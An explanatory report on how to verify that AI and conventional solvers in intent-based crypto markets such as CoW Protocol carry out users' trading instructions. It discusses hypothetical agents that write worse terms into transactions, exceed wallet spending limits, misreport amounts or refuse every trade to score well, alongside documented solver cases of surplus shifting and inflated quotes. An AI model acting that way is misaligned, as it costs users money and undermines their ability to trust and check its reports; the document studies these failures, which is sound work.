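# Verifying that AI solvers in decentralised markets follow their users' instructions

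## What does a user hand over to a solver?

A solver is a program, or the firm that runs it, that trades on a blockchain for other people. The user states a result, such as exchanging one asset for another at no worse than a certain price, and solvers compete to achieve it by any means they find. Developers call these markets intent-based. They handle billions of dollars a month, and AI systems have begun to take over parts of the work, such as turning a user's words into an order, searching for the trade, or both. Verification means establishing that what the solver did matches what the user asked for. Where a mismatch can occur depends on what the user hands over and at which step.

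### Why traders stopped choosing their own routes

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no single owner. An account holder changes the ledger by signing a message, called a transaction, with a secret cryptographic key and sending it to the network, which executes it. Once the network has recorded a transaction, nobody can easily reverse it. A token is an asset that exists as entries on the ledger. Ethereum, the blockchain that made this sort of finance popular, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold tokens and move them according to their code. Running them uses gas, a unit of computation, which the sender pays for in ether, Ethereum's own currency.

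A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts through which people swap tokens without handing them to a broker. It usually relies on a liquidity pool. Some people deposit two tokens in a contract, others trade against the deposit, and the contract sets the price from the two balances, in the simplest case by keeping their product constant. In a pool with 100 ether and 300,000 dollars, the starting price is 3,000 dollars per ether. A buyer who puts in 15,000 dollars gets 4.76 ether rather than 5, because the balances must still multiply to 30 million after the trade. If a second identical pool exists, splitting the purchase evenly between the two gives 4.88 ether (ignoring fees), which is worth almost 350 dollars more, less the gas for the extra step.

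Real traders choose among many pools with different sizes and fees, and the pools' balances change while they decide. They also pay gas even if their transaction fails. Pending transactions are often visible to others, so a bot that spots a large purchase can buy first, let that purchase push the price up, and sell straight afterwards. This is called a sandwich attack, and it leaves the victim near the worst price their settings allow. Profit from choosing which transactions run, and in what order, is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

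Users of CoW Protocol, one of the largest solver markets, no longer route the trade, pick a pool or set the gas, according to *How CoW Protocol Actually Works*, an introduction from CoW DAO, the organisation behind the protocol.

### An instruction to follow through the system

*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example that contains most of the difficulties. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, is trading and lending through smart contracts.) A user asks to "Swap 1,500 USDC to WETH today, minimum 0.50 WETH out", and adds two limits: "at most 0.5% slippage", and gas under 20 gwei.

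USDC is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one US dollar. WETH is "wrapped" ether: a contract issues one WETH for each ether deposited in it. WETH exists because ether doesn't follow ERC-20, the standard interface for tokens on Ethereum. CoW Protocol, the market that CoW DAO governs, supports only ERC-20 tokens, so someone has to wrap ether before it can trade there.

The minimum of 0.50 WETH for 1,500 USDC implies a limit price, the worst price the user agrees to accept, of 3,000 USDC per WETH. Anything the user receives above the minimum is surplus. Slippage is the difference between the quoted price and the price at which the trade executes. The 0.5% slippage limit therefore also restricts how bad the price can be, but relative to the quote rather than as a fixed amount.

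A gwei is a billionth of an ether, and 20 gwei is the price per unit of gas, not for the whole transaction. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units, the baseline in *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026). At 20 gwei, that transfer costs 0.00042 ether, or about 1.26 dollars at the price above. A swap uses more gas, and the amount depends on the route. "Today" is a deadline, but the user hasn't specified a time zone.

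### From words to settlement

On CoW Protocol, the instruction must first be translated into a structured order, which a person filling in a form can do as well as a program can. The software sends the user's request to the protocol, which deducts its own fee and the estimated cost of gas before returning a quote. According to CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed*, the software then subtracts any fee for the app that brought the customer, followed by the slippage tolerance. The remainder goes into the order as the minimum the user will receive.

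Suppose the quote before slippage is 0.51 WETH. Half a per cent less is 0.50745, which should be the signed minimum because it is stricter than the 0.50 in the instruction. If the quote were 0.501, the tolerance alone would permit 0.4985, so the user's floor of 0.50 should apply instead. The translator should therefore sign the higher of the two numbers. Signing 0.50 in both cases looks right but loses most of the protection the slippage clause was meant to provide.

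The other fields need similar decisions. CoW Protocol's *Intents* lists fields that include the two tokens, the amounts, the address that receives the proceeds, the order's expiry time, and whether solvers may fill it in part. Tokens appear as contract addresses and amounts as whole numbers of the smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places and WETH eighteen, so 1,500 USDC becomes 1,500,000,000 and 0.50745 WETH becomes 507,450,000,000,000,000. "Today" becomes a timestamp. No field clearly fits the gas clause. On CoW Protocol the solver sends the transaction, and the user pays for gas only through a deduction from the trade, so a translator has to drop the clause, approximate it, or hold the order back until gas is cheap.

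The user then signs the intent. A signed intent moves nothing by itself, but it authorises others to act. It works together with an earlier, broader permission called an approval, which lets a particular contract take a particular token out of the user's account. Solvers move users' tokens through these approvals. CoW Protocol's *Solvers* describes solvers as "bonded third parties", meaning that someone has deposited money the protocol can take as a penalty.

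Signed intents wait in an order book off the blockchain. According to CoW DAO, the protocol closes a batch about every 30 seconds and invites solvers to propose ways of filling it. A solver can send the order through pools, sell from its own stock of tokens, or match it against another user who wants the opposite trade (a "coincidence of wants", which gives CoW its name). The solvers whose proposals produce the most surplus win. CoW Protocol's *Flow of an order* notes one exception, the fast-path order, which settles outside the competition, straight after the user places it.

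Settlement is the last step. The winner submits its transaction to the settlement contract, which exchanges the assets if the signature, limit price and quantity pass its checks.

Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, examined 395 days of CoW trading on Ethereum up to March 2026 and found only about 22 solvers active on a typical day. The largest solver's average share of volume rose from roughly 30% to 40% after the protocol changed its reward rules in December 2025. By its own figures, CoW DAO (2026) handled 2.2 billion dollars of volume in May across 241,368 trades, or about 9,000 dollars a trade, down from 4.0 billion dollars of volume in April. CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review July 2026* (2026) puts spot trading on all decentralised exchanges at 176 billion dollars for July, so this one solver market is probably around one or two per cent of the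 total.

### Signing an order, or giving an agent the words

UniswapX, the other well-known market of this type, instead offers a Dutch auction as one of its formats, according to Uniswap. The amount that the user demands starts high and falls over time to a minimum. The trade goes to the first solver to find it worth doing (Uniswap calls solvers "fillers"). The user's tokens can move only if the amounts match those set by the auction at that moment.

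CoW Protocol and UniswapX are alike with respect to faithfulness. In both, the user signs a structured order, which the solver can fill or ignore but not change. The user hands over the choice of route and timing, along with the difference between the limit price and the best price available. If the user could have received 0.515 WETH and the solver delivers 0.508, the order has been filled correctly, but the user is about 21 dollars worse off.

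In the other arrangement, the user describes what they want in words and an agent builds the transaction. *OmniIntent* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these "LLM-driven solvers", which use large language models, with the typed orders of CoW and UniswapX. In its example, a user wants to stake 10 ether (lock it up to earn a return), borrow USDC below a certain interest rate, buy another asset and move that asset to a second blockchain before a deadline. Doing this by hand takes at least four transactions, and a form made for swaps can't express it. Typed orders can be extended beyond swaps, and in May 2026 CoW launched bundles that pack some borrowing strategies into a single signed intent. But someone has to design each new kind of typed order first, while a language model accepts whatever the user writes.

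Using a solver means granting wider authority. In the workflow that Pan and colleagues describe, the user authorises the solver in advance to act on their assets, and the solver then interprets the intent, creates the transactions and carries them out. They also describe a milder version, in which the solver presents a concrete proposal for the user to sign. The user can review the proposal before signing, but it consists largely of contract addresses, function names and long integers, which someone who chose to give the order in plain English is unlikely to read well.

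Yao and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure in which a malicious or buggy solver writes a minimum of 0.48 WETH into the transaction when the user specified 0.50. If the user has signed a structured order with the 0.50 minimum, the settlement contract prevents a lower payout. If the agent builds the transaction instead, 0.48 may be the only minimum that any contract receives, and the user could lose 0.02 WETH, about 60 dollars, in a trade that passes every on-chain check.

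But the first arrangement has the same weakness one step earlier, before any solver is involved. Suppose an app translates the instruction and writes 0.48, and the user signs without noticing the error. The order is now valid, and a solver that fills it at 0.48 has followed everything it was shown. A structured order therefore protects the user from the solver only to the extent that the translation was correct.

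### Which parts an AI system can take over

Xia and colleagues write the process as two functions, which is a handy way to keep the roles apart:

$$\mathcal{I}: NL \to 2^{Constraint} \qquad\qquad solv: 2^{Constraint} \times S \to T^*$$

Turning a user's instructions into transactions involves two functions. The first takes natural-language text and returns a set of constraints, each of which is either true or false of the ledger after the trade has run. The second takes those constraints and the current state $S$ of the ledger, and returns a sequence of transactions meant to satisfy them all. An AI system can perform either function, or both at once.

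An AI that only translates a user's request into an order does its work before the user signs, and ordinary solvers carry out the trade. In January, CoW DAO (2026) announced a connection of this kind with HeyElsaAI to bring intent-based swaps to AI agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an agent that also collects quotes from solvers, judges how well they executed the trade and records why it chose a route. This agent would be restricted to approved assets and a cap on exposure. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) attributes CoW's appeal for agents to the division of work, in which the agent decides which outcome to aim for and others optimise the execution.

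An AI that only solves receives an order that the user has already signed, and the learned model searches for a good way to fill it without changing its terms. Much of the software competing in this role uses older optimisation methods. *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (2025), for example, describes a program developed within a working CoW solver that generates candidate routes, keeps the better ones and recombines them, with fixed fallback rules for when the search goes wrong. It is not quite an AI solver, because no learned model makes the choices, but nothing in the signed order would prevent an AI solver from replacing it. The settlement contract applies the same checks whatever kind of program found the route, and the user may never learn which kind was used.

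When one model both interprets a user's goal and decides how to carry it out, the step of writing down the user's constraints can disappear. *Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this combined task, using 300 days of Ethereum activity. A model reads a goal, such as swapping 1,000 USDC for ether with minimal slippage, and has to output a contract address, a function name, the parameters and the amount of ether to send. The paper calls this translation, but the model also chooses the venue, which is a solver's work. It does not produce the set of constraints found in Xia and colleagues' scheme. A minimum output may survive as one of the parameters, but "minimal slippage" has become whatever number the model picked, and the transaction can't be checked against a separate statement of what the user wanted.

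It is hard to estimate how many people trade through agents, and the clearest recent number comes from outside blockchain markets. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reports the brokerage Robinhood's own figure that more than 150,000 of its customers had opened accounts for AI trading agents by late September 2026. The figure counts accounts, not trades, and Robinhood is a centralised broker, so it is better evidence of how willing people are to delegate than of what agents do on-chain.

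## What counts as a faithful solver?

Xia and colleagues separate translating from solving with two functions, which they also use to define solver faithfulness. It is one of eight security properties they list for systems in which agents act on blockchains, and they say current systems do not guarantee these properties.

### The definition in symbols

They write the property, their equation 6, as

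$$\forall\, C = \mathcal{I}(nl),\ \bar{t} = solv(C, s):\quad \bigwedge_{c \in C} c\big(\delta^*(s, \bar{t})\big) = true$$

As before, $\mathcal{I}$ turns the user's text, $nl$, into a set $C$ of true-or-false constraints $c$, and $solv$ turns $C$ and the current state $s$ into the transactions $\bar{t}$. The function $\delta$ is the blockchain's update rule, which takes a state and a valid transaction and returns the next state. $\delta^*$ applies that rule to the solver's transactions one after another, so $\delta^*(s, \bar{t})$ is the state of the ledger after they have all run. The large wedge joins all the constraints in $C$ with "and", and $\forall$ means that the condition must hold for every instruction. A solver is therefore faithful if its transactions always leave the ledger in a state where every constraint is true.

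Under this definition, a solver is either faithful or not, so a trade that meets four constraints out of five fails just as a theft does. That suits a machine check, but the result depends entirely on $C$. Xia and colleagues concede that they assume well-formed constraints, whereas a language model may produce "ambiguous or contradictory" ones. Missing constraints are probably worse than contradictory ones, which at least no solver can satisfy. If the translator returns an empty set, the "and" has nothing to test and comes out true, so a solver could take the 1,500 USDC, deliver nothing and still satisfy the equation. In *Intent2Tx*, Pan and colleagues describe the translation of fuzzy wording into precise calls as a critical gap in systems that otherwise handle signed intents well enough.

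Taken literally, the equation also struggles with the running instruction to swap 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH. A constraint applies only to the ledger afterwards. That ledger might record that the user owns 2.7 WETH, but not how much of it came from this trade. The slippage clause refers to a quote that was never on the ledger, and the gas clause concerns the price that the transaction paid, which the balances don't reveal. The translator can't fill in the missing numbers either, because $\mathcal{I}$ receives the text and nothing else. The repair is small: let each constraint compare the states before and after, and let it refer to the quote and to the transaction itself. (The function that Xia and colleagues use for rewards and penalties already takes both states.)

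### Three levels of faithfulness

With that repair, equation 6 captures constraint satisfaction, meaning every condition the user stated holds. Users usually want more from a solver. Best execution means the user got the best result available at the time among a stated set of venues. Fit with purpose means the result serves the user's reason for trading, including anything the user left out of the instruction.

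Invented figures can illustrate the gap between these levels. Suppose the best route yields 0.520 WETH after all costs, and the app quotes the user that amount. The 0.5% slippage cap then implies a minimum of 0.520 × 0.995 = 0.5174 WETH. Suppose also that the app carelessly recorded only the 0.50 WETH minimum in the signed intent.

| WETH delivered | Signed intent (at least 0.50) | Instruction (at least 0.5174) | Best execution (0.520) |
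|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.501 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.518 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.520 | passes | passes | passes |

If the solver delivers 0.501 WETH, the settlement contract completes the exchange and nothing on-chain looks wrong, but the user receives 0.0164 WETH (about $47) less than the instruction guaranteed. If it delivers 0.518 WETH, it meets the instruction as written, and the user receives only about $6 less than the best route would have provided. But if every trade in the $2.2 billion that CoW DAO reported for May had fallen short of the best route by the same proportion, users would have lost about $8.5 million that month, even though every trade met its constraints.

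How well the figure of 0.5174 protects the user depends on the quote used to calculate it. *DeFiFlowBench* (2026), a benchmark for turning plain-language requests into DeFi workflows, notes that this quote already includes the trade's own effect on the pool, so the slippage bound protects the user only against price moves between quote and execution. If the app had quoted a poor route at 0.505, the same 0.5% cap would have allowed as little as 0.5025, and a delivery of 0.503 would have passed. The benchmark's score for whether safety settings are complete has a similar limit, since it doesn't test whether the values match what the user wanted.

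Best execution needs a different kind of test. One way to write it is

$$a(s, \bar{t}) \;\geq\; \max_{r \in R}\, a(s, r) - \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the amount the user receives after costs, $R$ is the set of possible routes through the stated venues, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The right-hand side ranges over trades that nobody made, so the ledger alone can't settle the matter. Somebody has to reconstruct the state $s$, agree on $R$ and search it again. If $R$ includes a solver's own stock of tokens or private offers from dealers, outsiders can't repeat the search at all. A translator could avoid the problem by finding the maximum itself and signing it as the limit price, but then it has done the solver's job, and the order would fail whenever the price slipped.

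*An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) presents the central question of these markets as whether a solver has an incentive to execute at "optimal" prices. The paper treats the user as a principal and the solver as an agent in the economic sense, someone who acts for another and may have different interests. Contracts between principals and agents usually leave something unspecified, which here is the gap between 0.5174 and 0.520.

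For fit with purpose, suppose the user wants the WETH to repay a loan of 0.519 WETH before midnight. A delivery of 0.518 WETH satisfies the instruction but is too small to repay the loan. Or suppose the user wants ether to pay for gas. Even 0.520 WETH is then no use until somebody unwraps it. No formula over ledger states can detect either failure unless the user says more, so testing fit with purpose eventually requires asking the user.

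### Judging the procedure instead of the result

Another option is to check whether the solver followed a method it had announced, regardless of the result. *Walraswap* (Yuhjtman, 2023) proposed a way to find a single set of prices for a whole batch of orders. Its latest revision, from 30 September 2026 or later, adds a design for an exchange built on this idea, including a definition of an honest solver.

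Under that definition, a solver publishes every valid order it sees up to a cutoff time, in a signed chain of messages sent about ten times a second. It then applies a fixed, public, deterministic algorithm to all those orders and the current state of the outside pools. Finally, it submits the resulting batch before a second deadline, unless the batch is empty. The solver chooses its own validity rules, timings and algorithm, but it must commit to them publicly well in advance, and it is honest if it keeps to that commitment. Yuhjtman offers this as one plausible formulation that the community may revise.

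Anyone can rerun the algorithm on the published input and compare the result with the batch. Checking that the input was complete is harder, because an order missing from the log may never have reached the solver, or the solver may have suppressed it, and network delays make the two cases look alike. Yuhjtman expects other participants to flag omissions and holders of the exchange's governance token to vote offenders out, and accepts that their judgments will be "slightly subjective".

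A solver can be honest in this sense and still fall well short of best execution. Suppose the pool from the earlier example holds 100 ether and 300,000 dollars, and a batch contains one order to spend 15,000 dollars. A user who trades with the pool directly gets 4.76 ether. In Yuhjtman's scheme, a solver that does exactly what it promised fills the order at the price the pool shows after the batch, about 3,293 dollars, so the user gets 4.55 ether. The solver needs to pay only about 14,320 dollars into the pool, and the protocol splits the remaining 680 or so among itself, the solver and the block builder. These figures ignore fees and gas. The gap shrinks with deeper pools or orders on the other side, and a limit price would protect the user from the worst of it.

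The test of quality therefore applies to the algorithm rather than the trade, and token holders have to judge the algorithm when they admit a solver. The definition also excludes some good solvers. A firm that finds its routes with a privately held language model can't publish a deterministic algorithm, even if its users do well.

### Four hard cases

Xia and colleagues make no exception for instructions that are impossible to complete. If gas stays at 35 gwei all day, nobody can complete the running instruction, which requires gas under 20 gwei today. Every solver then violates equation 6, even one that sensibly does nothing, because the user is left without the 0.50 WETH. Yuhjtman's definition handles this better, since each order caps gas relative to the trade's value and the algorithm can leave out an order that isn't viable under its cap. *DeFiFlowBench* goes further and counts blocked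 trades and unfilled limit orders as safe outcomes, but on that measure alone, a solver that refused everything would get a perfect score. A reasonable amendment to equation 6 would let a solver decline and leave the ledger unchanged, while treating a needless refusal as a failure of best execution. Telling the user early that an instruction may be impossible also helps. *OmniIntent*, by Pan and colleagues, includes a feasibility checker that simulates future ledger states and estimates the chance of success, with a reported accuracy of 99.2%.

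Users don't always state their preferences. A user who writes "today" may expect the WETH within minutes, but a solver that delivers at ten to midnight still passes equation 6. Because $\mathcal{I}$ depends on the text alone, two users who type the same words get the same constraints even if only one of them is in a hurry. Yuhjtman's solver has no information about urgency either, since it works from how much each order would trade at each price. A translator could guess and add "within ten minutes", but then it might block a good trade over a condition the user never set. Yao and colleagues go further by asking whether a transaction "faithfully realizes" the user's intent under a deployment policy, which can include legal screens. Their checker is even supposed to reject some cases where the instructions themselves ask for public broadcast and tolerance of slippage. Stopping such a trade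 may be wise, but it relies on a view about what users ought to want.

*The price can move between signing and settlement.* In Equation 6, the transactions execute from the same state $s$ that the solver used to choose them. In practice, other trades execute in between, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. Suppose the best route falls from 0.520 to 0.510 WETH by settlement. A solver that delivers 0.510 has achieved best execution but broken the instruction, and it should have waited. If the best route instead rises to 0.540, delivering 0.519 satisfies the instruction but gives the user about 58 dollars less than the best route would have. A claim of best execution must therefore specify when the routes are compared. The procedural definition has an advantage here because its cutoff and published inputs let a reviewer judge the solver on what it could have known.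 The user still bears the price risk after the cutoff, protected only by the limit price.

*Two users whose interests conflict.* Suppose two people send the running instruction at once, both with a quote of 0.520. The first trade through the pools gets 0.520 and moves the price, so the second gets only 0.512. Either instruction is feasible alone, but the solver can't satisfy both, and an equal split would give each user 0.516, which violates both caps. Equation 6 covers only one instruction at a time, so it doesn't settle what the solver should do. Yuhjtman's orders can fill in part at a common price, which reduces the conflict, although gas costs may still force the algorithm to drop some of them.

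Other rules for choosing between users can favour those who set looser limits. Yuhjtman points out that CoW Protocol has historically aimed for the largest surplus, and that surplus depends on the limit each user declares. Suppose there is room for one trade at 0.518. Filling an order with a minimum of 0.50 creates 0.018 WETH of surplus, while filling one with a minimum of 0.5174 creates 0.0006. The looser order therefore scores thirty times higher, and the user whose app translated the slippage clause correctly may not get the trade. The solver can also have a stake of its own, and Yuhjtman allows that even an honest solver may gain by choosing its own trades last, after seeing everyone else's.

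Checking the outcome seems the better way to tell whether one user got what they asked for, while checking the procedure seems better for judging how a solver treats many users at once. Because this report is about following users' instructions, the outcome has to come first, and evidence about procedure can supplement it when the outcome depended on luck or on other people's orders.

### Permission, proof, explanation and motive

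Authorisation is the closest of several properties that sound like faithfulness but are easier to establish. *SoK* (2025), a survey of preconfirmations (early promises that a transaction will go through), describes an intent as including the conditions under which users permit others to move their funds. Permission is usually looser than the instruction. For example, the delivery of 0.501 WETH met the signed conditions but not the spoken ones. An agent can also follow the instruction but exceed its authority, as it would if the user's wallet let it spend at most 1,000 USDC a day and it swapped all 1,500 at the best price. Xia and colleagues give authorisation its own equation, under which the ledger must not change if the permission policy denies a transaction. They require this even when an agent combines transactions that are permissible one by one, so splitting the swap into two of 750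 USDC shouldn't get around the limit.

Verified inference is evidence that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. In Xia and colleagues' equation for it, an accepted proof guarantees that a transaction's actual output equals its claimed output. The equation doesn't include the user's instruction. If a model is given "minimum 0.50" and outputs 0.48, a valid proof confirms that the model output 0.48. A transaction that delivers 0.520 WETH has served the user even if no one can prove which model chose the route.

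An explanation is even weaker evidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that agents keep a record of their reasons. An agent could truthfully record that it chose a pool because the pool pays the agent's developer a commission, but that honesty would not improve the trade. It could also record a made-up reason for an excellent trade. Research on language models often uses "faithfulness" to mean that a model's stated reasons match its actual computation, which is a separate question from whether a solver did what the user asked.

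None of the definitions depends on why the solver acted. Xia and colleagues list an unfaithful solver under "Intent Deception", but equation 6 has no term for deceit. The 0.48 minimum in Yao and colleagues' example could come from malice or a bug, and the transaction would be the same. Yuhjtman also defines honesty by what solvers do, and he expects them to be honest because they want to stay in business. Motives matter to someone deciding whether to use the solver again, since a bug and a fraud call for different remedies. To judge the trade itself, a reviewer needs the instruction, the state of the market and the amount of WETH that arrived.

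## In what ways can a solver act against an instruction?

Most documented complaints about solvers concern trades that passed every on-chain check. CoW DAO has had to spell out what it objects to in such trades, and the main text is *CIP-11* (2022), a proposal by marco, harisang and colleagues (people on CoW's forum post under handles). It forbids solvers to:

- settle orders at worse prices than users would get on prominent public exchanges
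- inflate their own score with fake tokens or by trading with themselves
- use the settlement contract's own token balances, except to replace a legitimate trade with a public pool and so save gas
- misreport the amounts that their transactions transfer
- move surplus from one order to another
- cause any other intentional harm to users or the protocol, with CoW DAO as the judge

The current version, CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules*, adds a ban on bidding more than a solver can deliver. It also lists skipping actions that the user attached to the order as an example of "other" harm.

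Not every action on this list goes against the user's instruction. For example, a solver that inflates its score takes money from the protocol or from its rivals, but the user may still get exactly what they asked for. The list also omits collusion and trading on knowledge of an order, and it assumes that the user has signed a structured order.

### Changing the terms

An agent that builds the transaction itself can change any term in it. In Yao and colleagues' example, it sets a minimum of 0.48 WETH instead of 0.50. Changing the token can cost the user far more, because anyone can issue a token called WETH at another contract address, and the user then owns a worthless asset. The agent can also steal the tokens by changing the receiving address.

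A later deadline lets the solver wait and fill the order only if the price moves against the user. Suppose the user said "today" and the agent wrote "next week", with a minimum of 0.5174 WETH. If ether falls from about 2,885 dollars to 2,700 in the meantime, the solver can buy that WETH for 1,397 dollars and collect the user's 1,500. If ether rises, the solver ignores the order.

All these changes break constraint satisfaction, whether a dishonest solver makes them or a language model makes them by mistake. The disputes on CoW's forum are about other things, as expected, because a contract checks every trade against a signed order.

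### Keeping the surplus

A solver can violate best execution while meeting the instruction's other requirements. For example, when the best route yields 0.520 WETH, it can deliver the signed minimum of 0.50 and keep the other 0.02, about 58 dollars.

A solver's incentive to do this depends on how the market pays it. *CIP-Draft*, a 2025 proposal by a forum member called Nikita, would give CoW's solvers a share of protocol revenue. Another member, AndreaC, replied that solvers on UniswapX and 1inch Fusion (a third solver market) make their money from this difference, whereas CoW pays solvers separately so that they can pass all of it on to users. Nikita complained that CoW capped the payment. In the 3–10% of auctions that reached the cap, a solver gained nothing by finding the user a better price and had a reason to raise its own fee instead.

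CoW's solvers can also abuse the fee on limit orders that wait a long time for their price. The user signs these orders with no fee, and the solver sets one, meant to cover gas, when it fills the order. *Guidelines for solver-computed fees for long-standing limit orders* treats systematic abuse of this fee as grounds for slashing, but also reports that most solvers' estimates were close to the true cost.

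In *RediSwap*, Zhang, Yang and Zhang (2024) looked at 726,789 UniswapX orders from September 2023 to August 2024 and estimated that solvers had filled over 84% of them from their own assets. On CoW, the share was between 12.5% and 17.7%. Because no public dataset records how a solver fills an order, *RediSwap* assumes that the tokens came from the solver if a transaction contains one user order and touches no liquidity pool.

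The heuristic identifies where the tokens came from but doesn't test whether the price was fair. A dealer with WETH in stock pays no pool fee and can replace what it sells on a centralised exchange. If the best pool route yields 0.518 WETH and the dealer can restock at a price equivalent to 0.522, it can deliver 0.520 at a profit, and the user gets more than the pools would have provided. A solver can also route an order through pools and skim the proceeds, and the 84% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

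Zhang and colleagues are concerned that a UniswapX solver that meets the order's terms has no incentive to deliver more, whereas a CoW solver has to beat its rivals' offers. This is true but incomplete, because a solver that waits for the Dutch auction to reach a lower amount may lose the order to a quicker one. So the outcome depends on how many solvers are actually competing. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, found that only two market makers accounted for more than 90% of UniswapX's volume.

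They also measured prices directly. For each filled order they simulated the same trade in a single Uniswap pool, as the pool stood just before the block, and calculated

$$W = \frac{a_{solver} - a_{pool}}{a_{pool}}$$

where $a_{solver}$ is what the user received and $a_{pool}$ is what the pool would have paid after gas and fees. For swaps between USDC and WETH, all three solver markets beat the pool from Uniswap's older version 2. Against the deeper version 3 pool, only CoW did consistently better. UniswapX was up to 0.1% ahead on larger trades, while below 5 ether its results were noisy and drifted from zero to negative. The running instruction, at about half an ether, falls in that weak range. More than 85% of UniswapX's volume in this study came from market makers' own liquidity, so fills of this kind seem to have done about as well as one good pool.

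That is mild evidence against gross harm and weak evidence of best execution. The benchmark never splits a trade between pools, although any modern router would, and the data omit orders that solvers chose not to fill. The paper is newer than *RediSwap*, but its price data, from August 2023 to February 2024, are not. Zhang's 2026 study covers trades on CoW and UniswapX up to 30 March 2026 and compares each one with a reference price for that minute. This comparison is a better measure of harm than the source of the tokens.

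There is also a reasonable argument for letting a solver keep some of the surplus. If a market doesn't pay its solvers, the surplus they keep is their wage, and nobody would fill the order without it. The objectionable part is anything above what a competing solver would have charged for the job.

### Moving surplus from one user to another

A solver that fills several orders together can favour one user at another's expense without changing the total surplus. In the simplest case, two users want opposite trades of the same size. Any price between their two limits produces the same total surplus, so the scoring formula that *CIP-11* describes gives the same score to a price in the middle as to one that gives all the surplus to one user. Marco and colleagues use the outside market to determine the fair price, since neither user should do worse than they would in a public pool.

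A less obvious case involves two users who don't trade with each other. Suppose Alice sells 1,500 USDC for WETH and Bob sells 1,500 DAI, another dollar token, for WETH. Each could get 0.520 WETH, but the solver delivers 0.515 to Alice and 0.525 to Bob, which leaves the total unchanged at 1.040. CoW requires a single price per token within a batch, but nobody in this batch trades USDC against DAI, so the solver can price the two slightly differently. *CIP-11* tries to rule this out with "local token conservation", which requires that no outside tokens enter or leave the cycle of trades that serves an order. The solver breaks this rule by moving 0.005 WETH from Alice's cycle to Bob's.

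*Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* gives the CoW core team's account of how this happened with real money in 2025. A CoW AMM is a liquidity pool that trades through CoW's auctions, so a batch can award surplus to the pool as well as to a person. In the case that attracted attention, a user was selling WETH for cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin. One solver settled the order in the same batch as a trade by a CoW AMM, and the user received 29.6442 cbBTC.

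The core team judged that result against what the user could have got from Uniswap alone. Selling the WETH for WBTC, another bitcoin-backed token, would have produced 29.77 WBTC, and selling that would have produced 29.67 cbBTC. The user was short by at least 0.026 cbBTC, worth about 0.862 ether at the time, or a little under 0.1% of the order. According to the team, the pool's gain was far larger. The solver had found extra value by combining the two trades, and nearly all of it went to the pool.

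The solver had not broken CoW's usual price rule, EBBO ("Ethereum's best bid and offer"). EBBO guarantees users at least what they would get from major public pools by certain simple routes, and the route through WBTC was too complex to count. The simple routes would have yielded only 25.97 cbBTC. The user received 14% more than that, so the solver could have withheld another 3.6 cbBTC without breaking the rule. The team had to rely on the ban on moving surplus instead.

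The team also admits that nobody investigated alerts from its monitoring tools in time. It began reviewing the flagged transactions on 24 March 2025, several days before the case became public on X. By the time of the post, the solver had reimbursed a few users for the full amount shifted, rather than just the shortfall against Uniswap.

The post doesn't name or quote the solver, but the facts the team concedes make a reasonable defence. In many of the affected trades the solver had respected EBBO, and in most of those the user wouldn't have done better on Uniswap. The official test for moved surplus is not well defined in every case, so a solver can't simply run it before submitting. The solver also paid promptly when asked. However, it had moved surplus many times. This doesn't necessarily mean the moves were planned, since a program that maximises total surplus need not account for who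 receives it, and the post identifies no benefit to the solver. Even so, the users lost something that CoW's rules entitled them to.

CoW's developers had run into the general problem before. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* reports that some settlements missed the fair price because of how solvers shared surplus among traders. *CIP-52* acknowledges that a few trades were unfavourable even though they stayed within the user's limit.

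### Promising more than the solver delivers

Solvers win work by promising good results, so they have a reason to exaggerate. CoW calls a small exaggeration "pennying": the solver reports slightly more surplus than its solution produces and hopes that the reward, or a lucky price movement, will cover the difference. *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions* reports that this was instrumental in winning many batches, partly because many contained a single order that was easy to match. The user can gain from pennying, because under CoW's accounting the solver bears any shortfall and may end up subsidising the trade. However, it can take work away from an honest solver with an equal or better route.

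Inflated quotes can hurt the user directly, because the quote determines the minimum the user signs. Suppose a solver quotes 0.530 WETH when the best route yields 0.520. With 0.5% slippage the minimum becomes 0.5274, and no solver can fill the order without a loss until the price moves. A participant in the *CIP-Draft* debate describes solvers who quoted too optimistically and still collected rewards while users got worse outcomes. The participant says this continued until a rule called CIP-72 required solvers to execute at the prices they had quoted.

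A solver can also win an auction and then fail to submit the transaction. On 12 March 2026 a user swapped $50.4 million in dollar tokens deposited in the lending protocol Aave for a deposit of Aave's own token, AAVE, worth about $36,000. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap disaster* (2026), the best early quotes would have returned $5 million to $6 million. CoW's software rejected them because of an outdated gas limit, so the order's limit price came from the one quote that passed, for about 329 AAVE. A solver that CoW calls Solver E then found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but submitted neither transaction. It then stopped bidding, and a weaker solver filled the order.

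Solver E broke no constraint in the signed order and has no obvious gain to show for its behaviour, so a technical fault is at least as likely as bad faith. It wasn't the main cause of the loss either. Aave blamed an illiquid market and pointed out that the user had ticked a box accepting a possible total loss. CoW's own list of causes includes the gas limit and the size of the order. But CoW also conceded that its auction had no means of detecting a solver that keeps winning and failing to deliver. (MEV Blocker's *Solver competition rules*, a fuller copy of CoW's rules, gives an auction's winner three blocks on Ethereum, roughly 36 seconds, before the solution counts as not submitted.)

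### Leaving out attached actions

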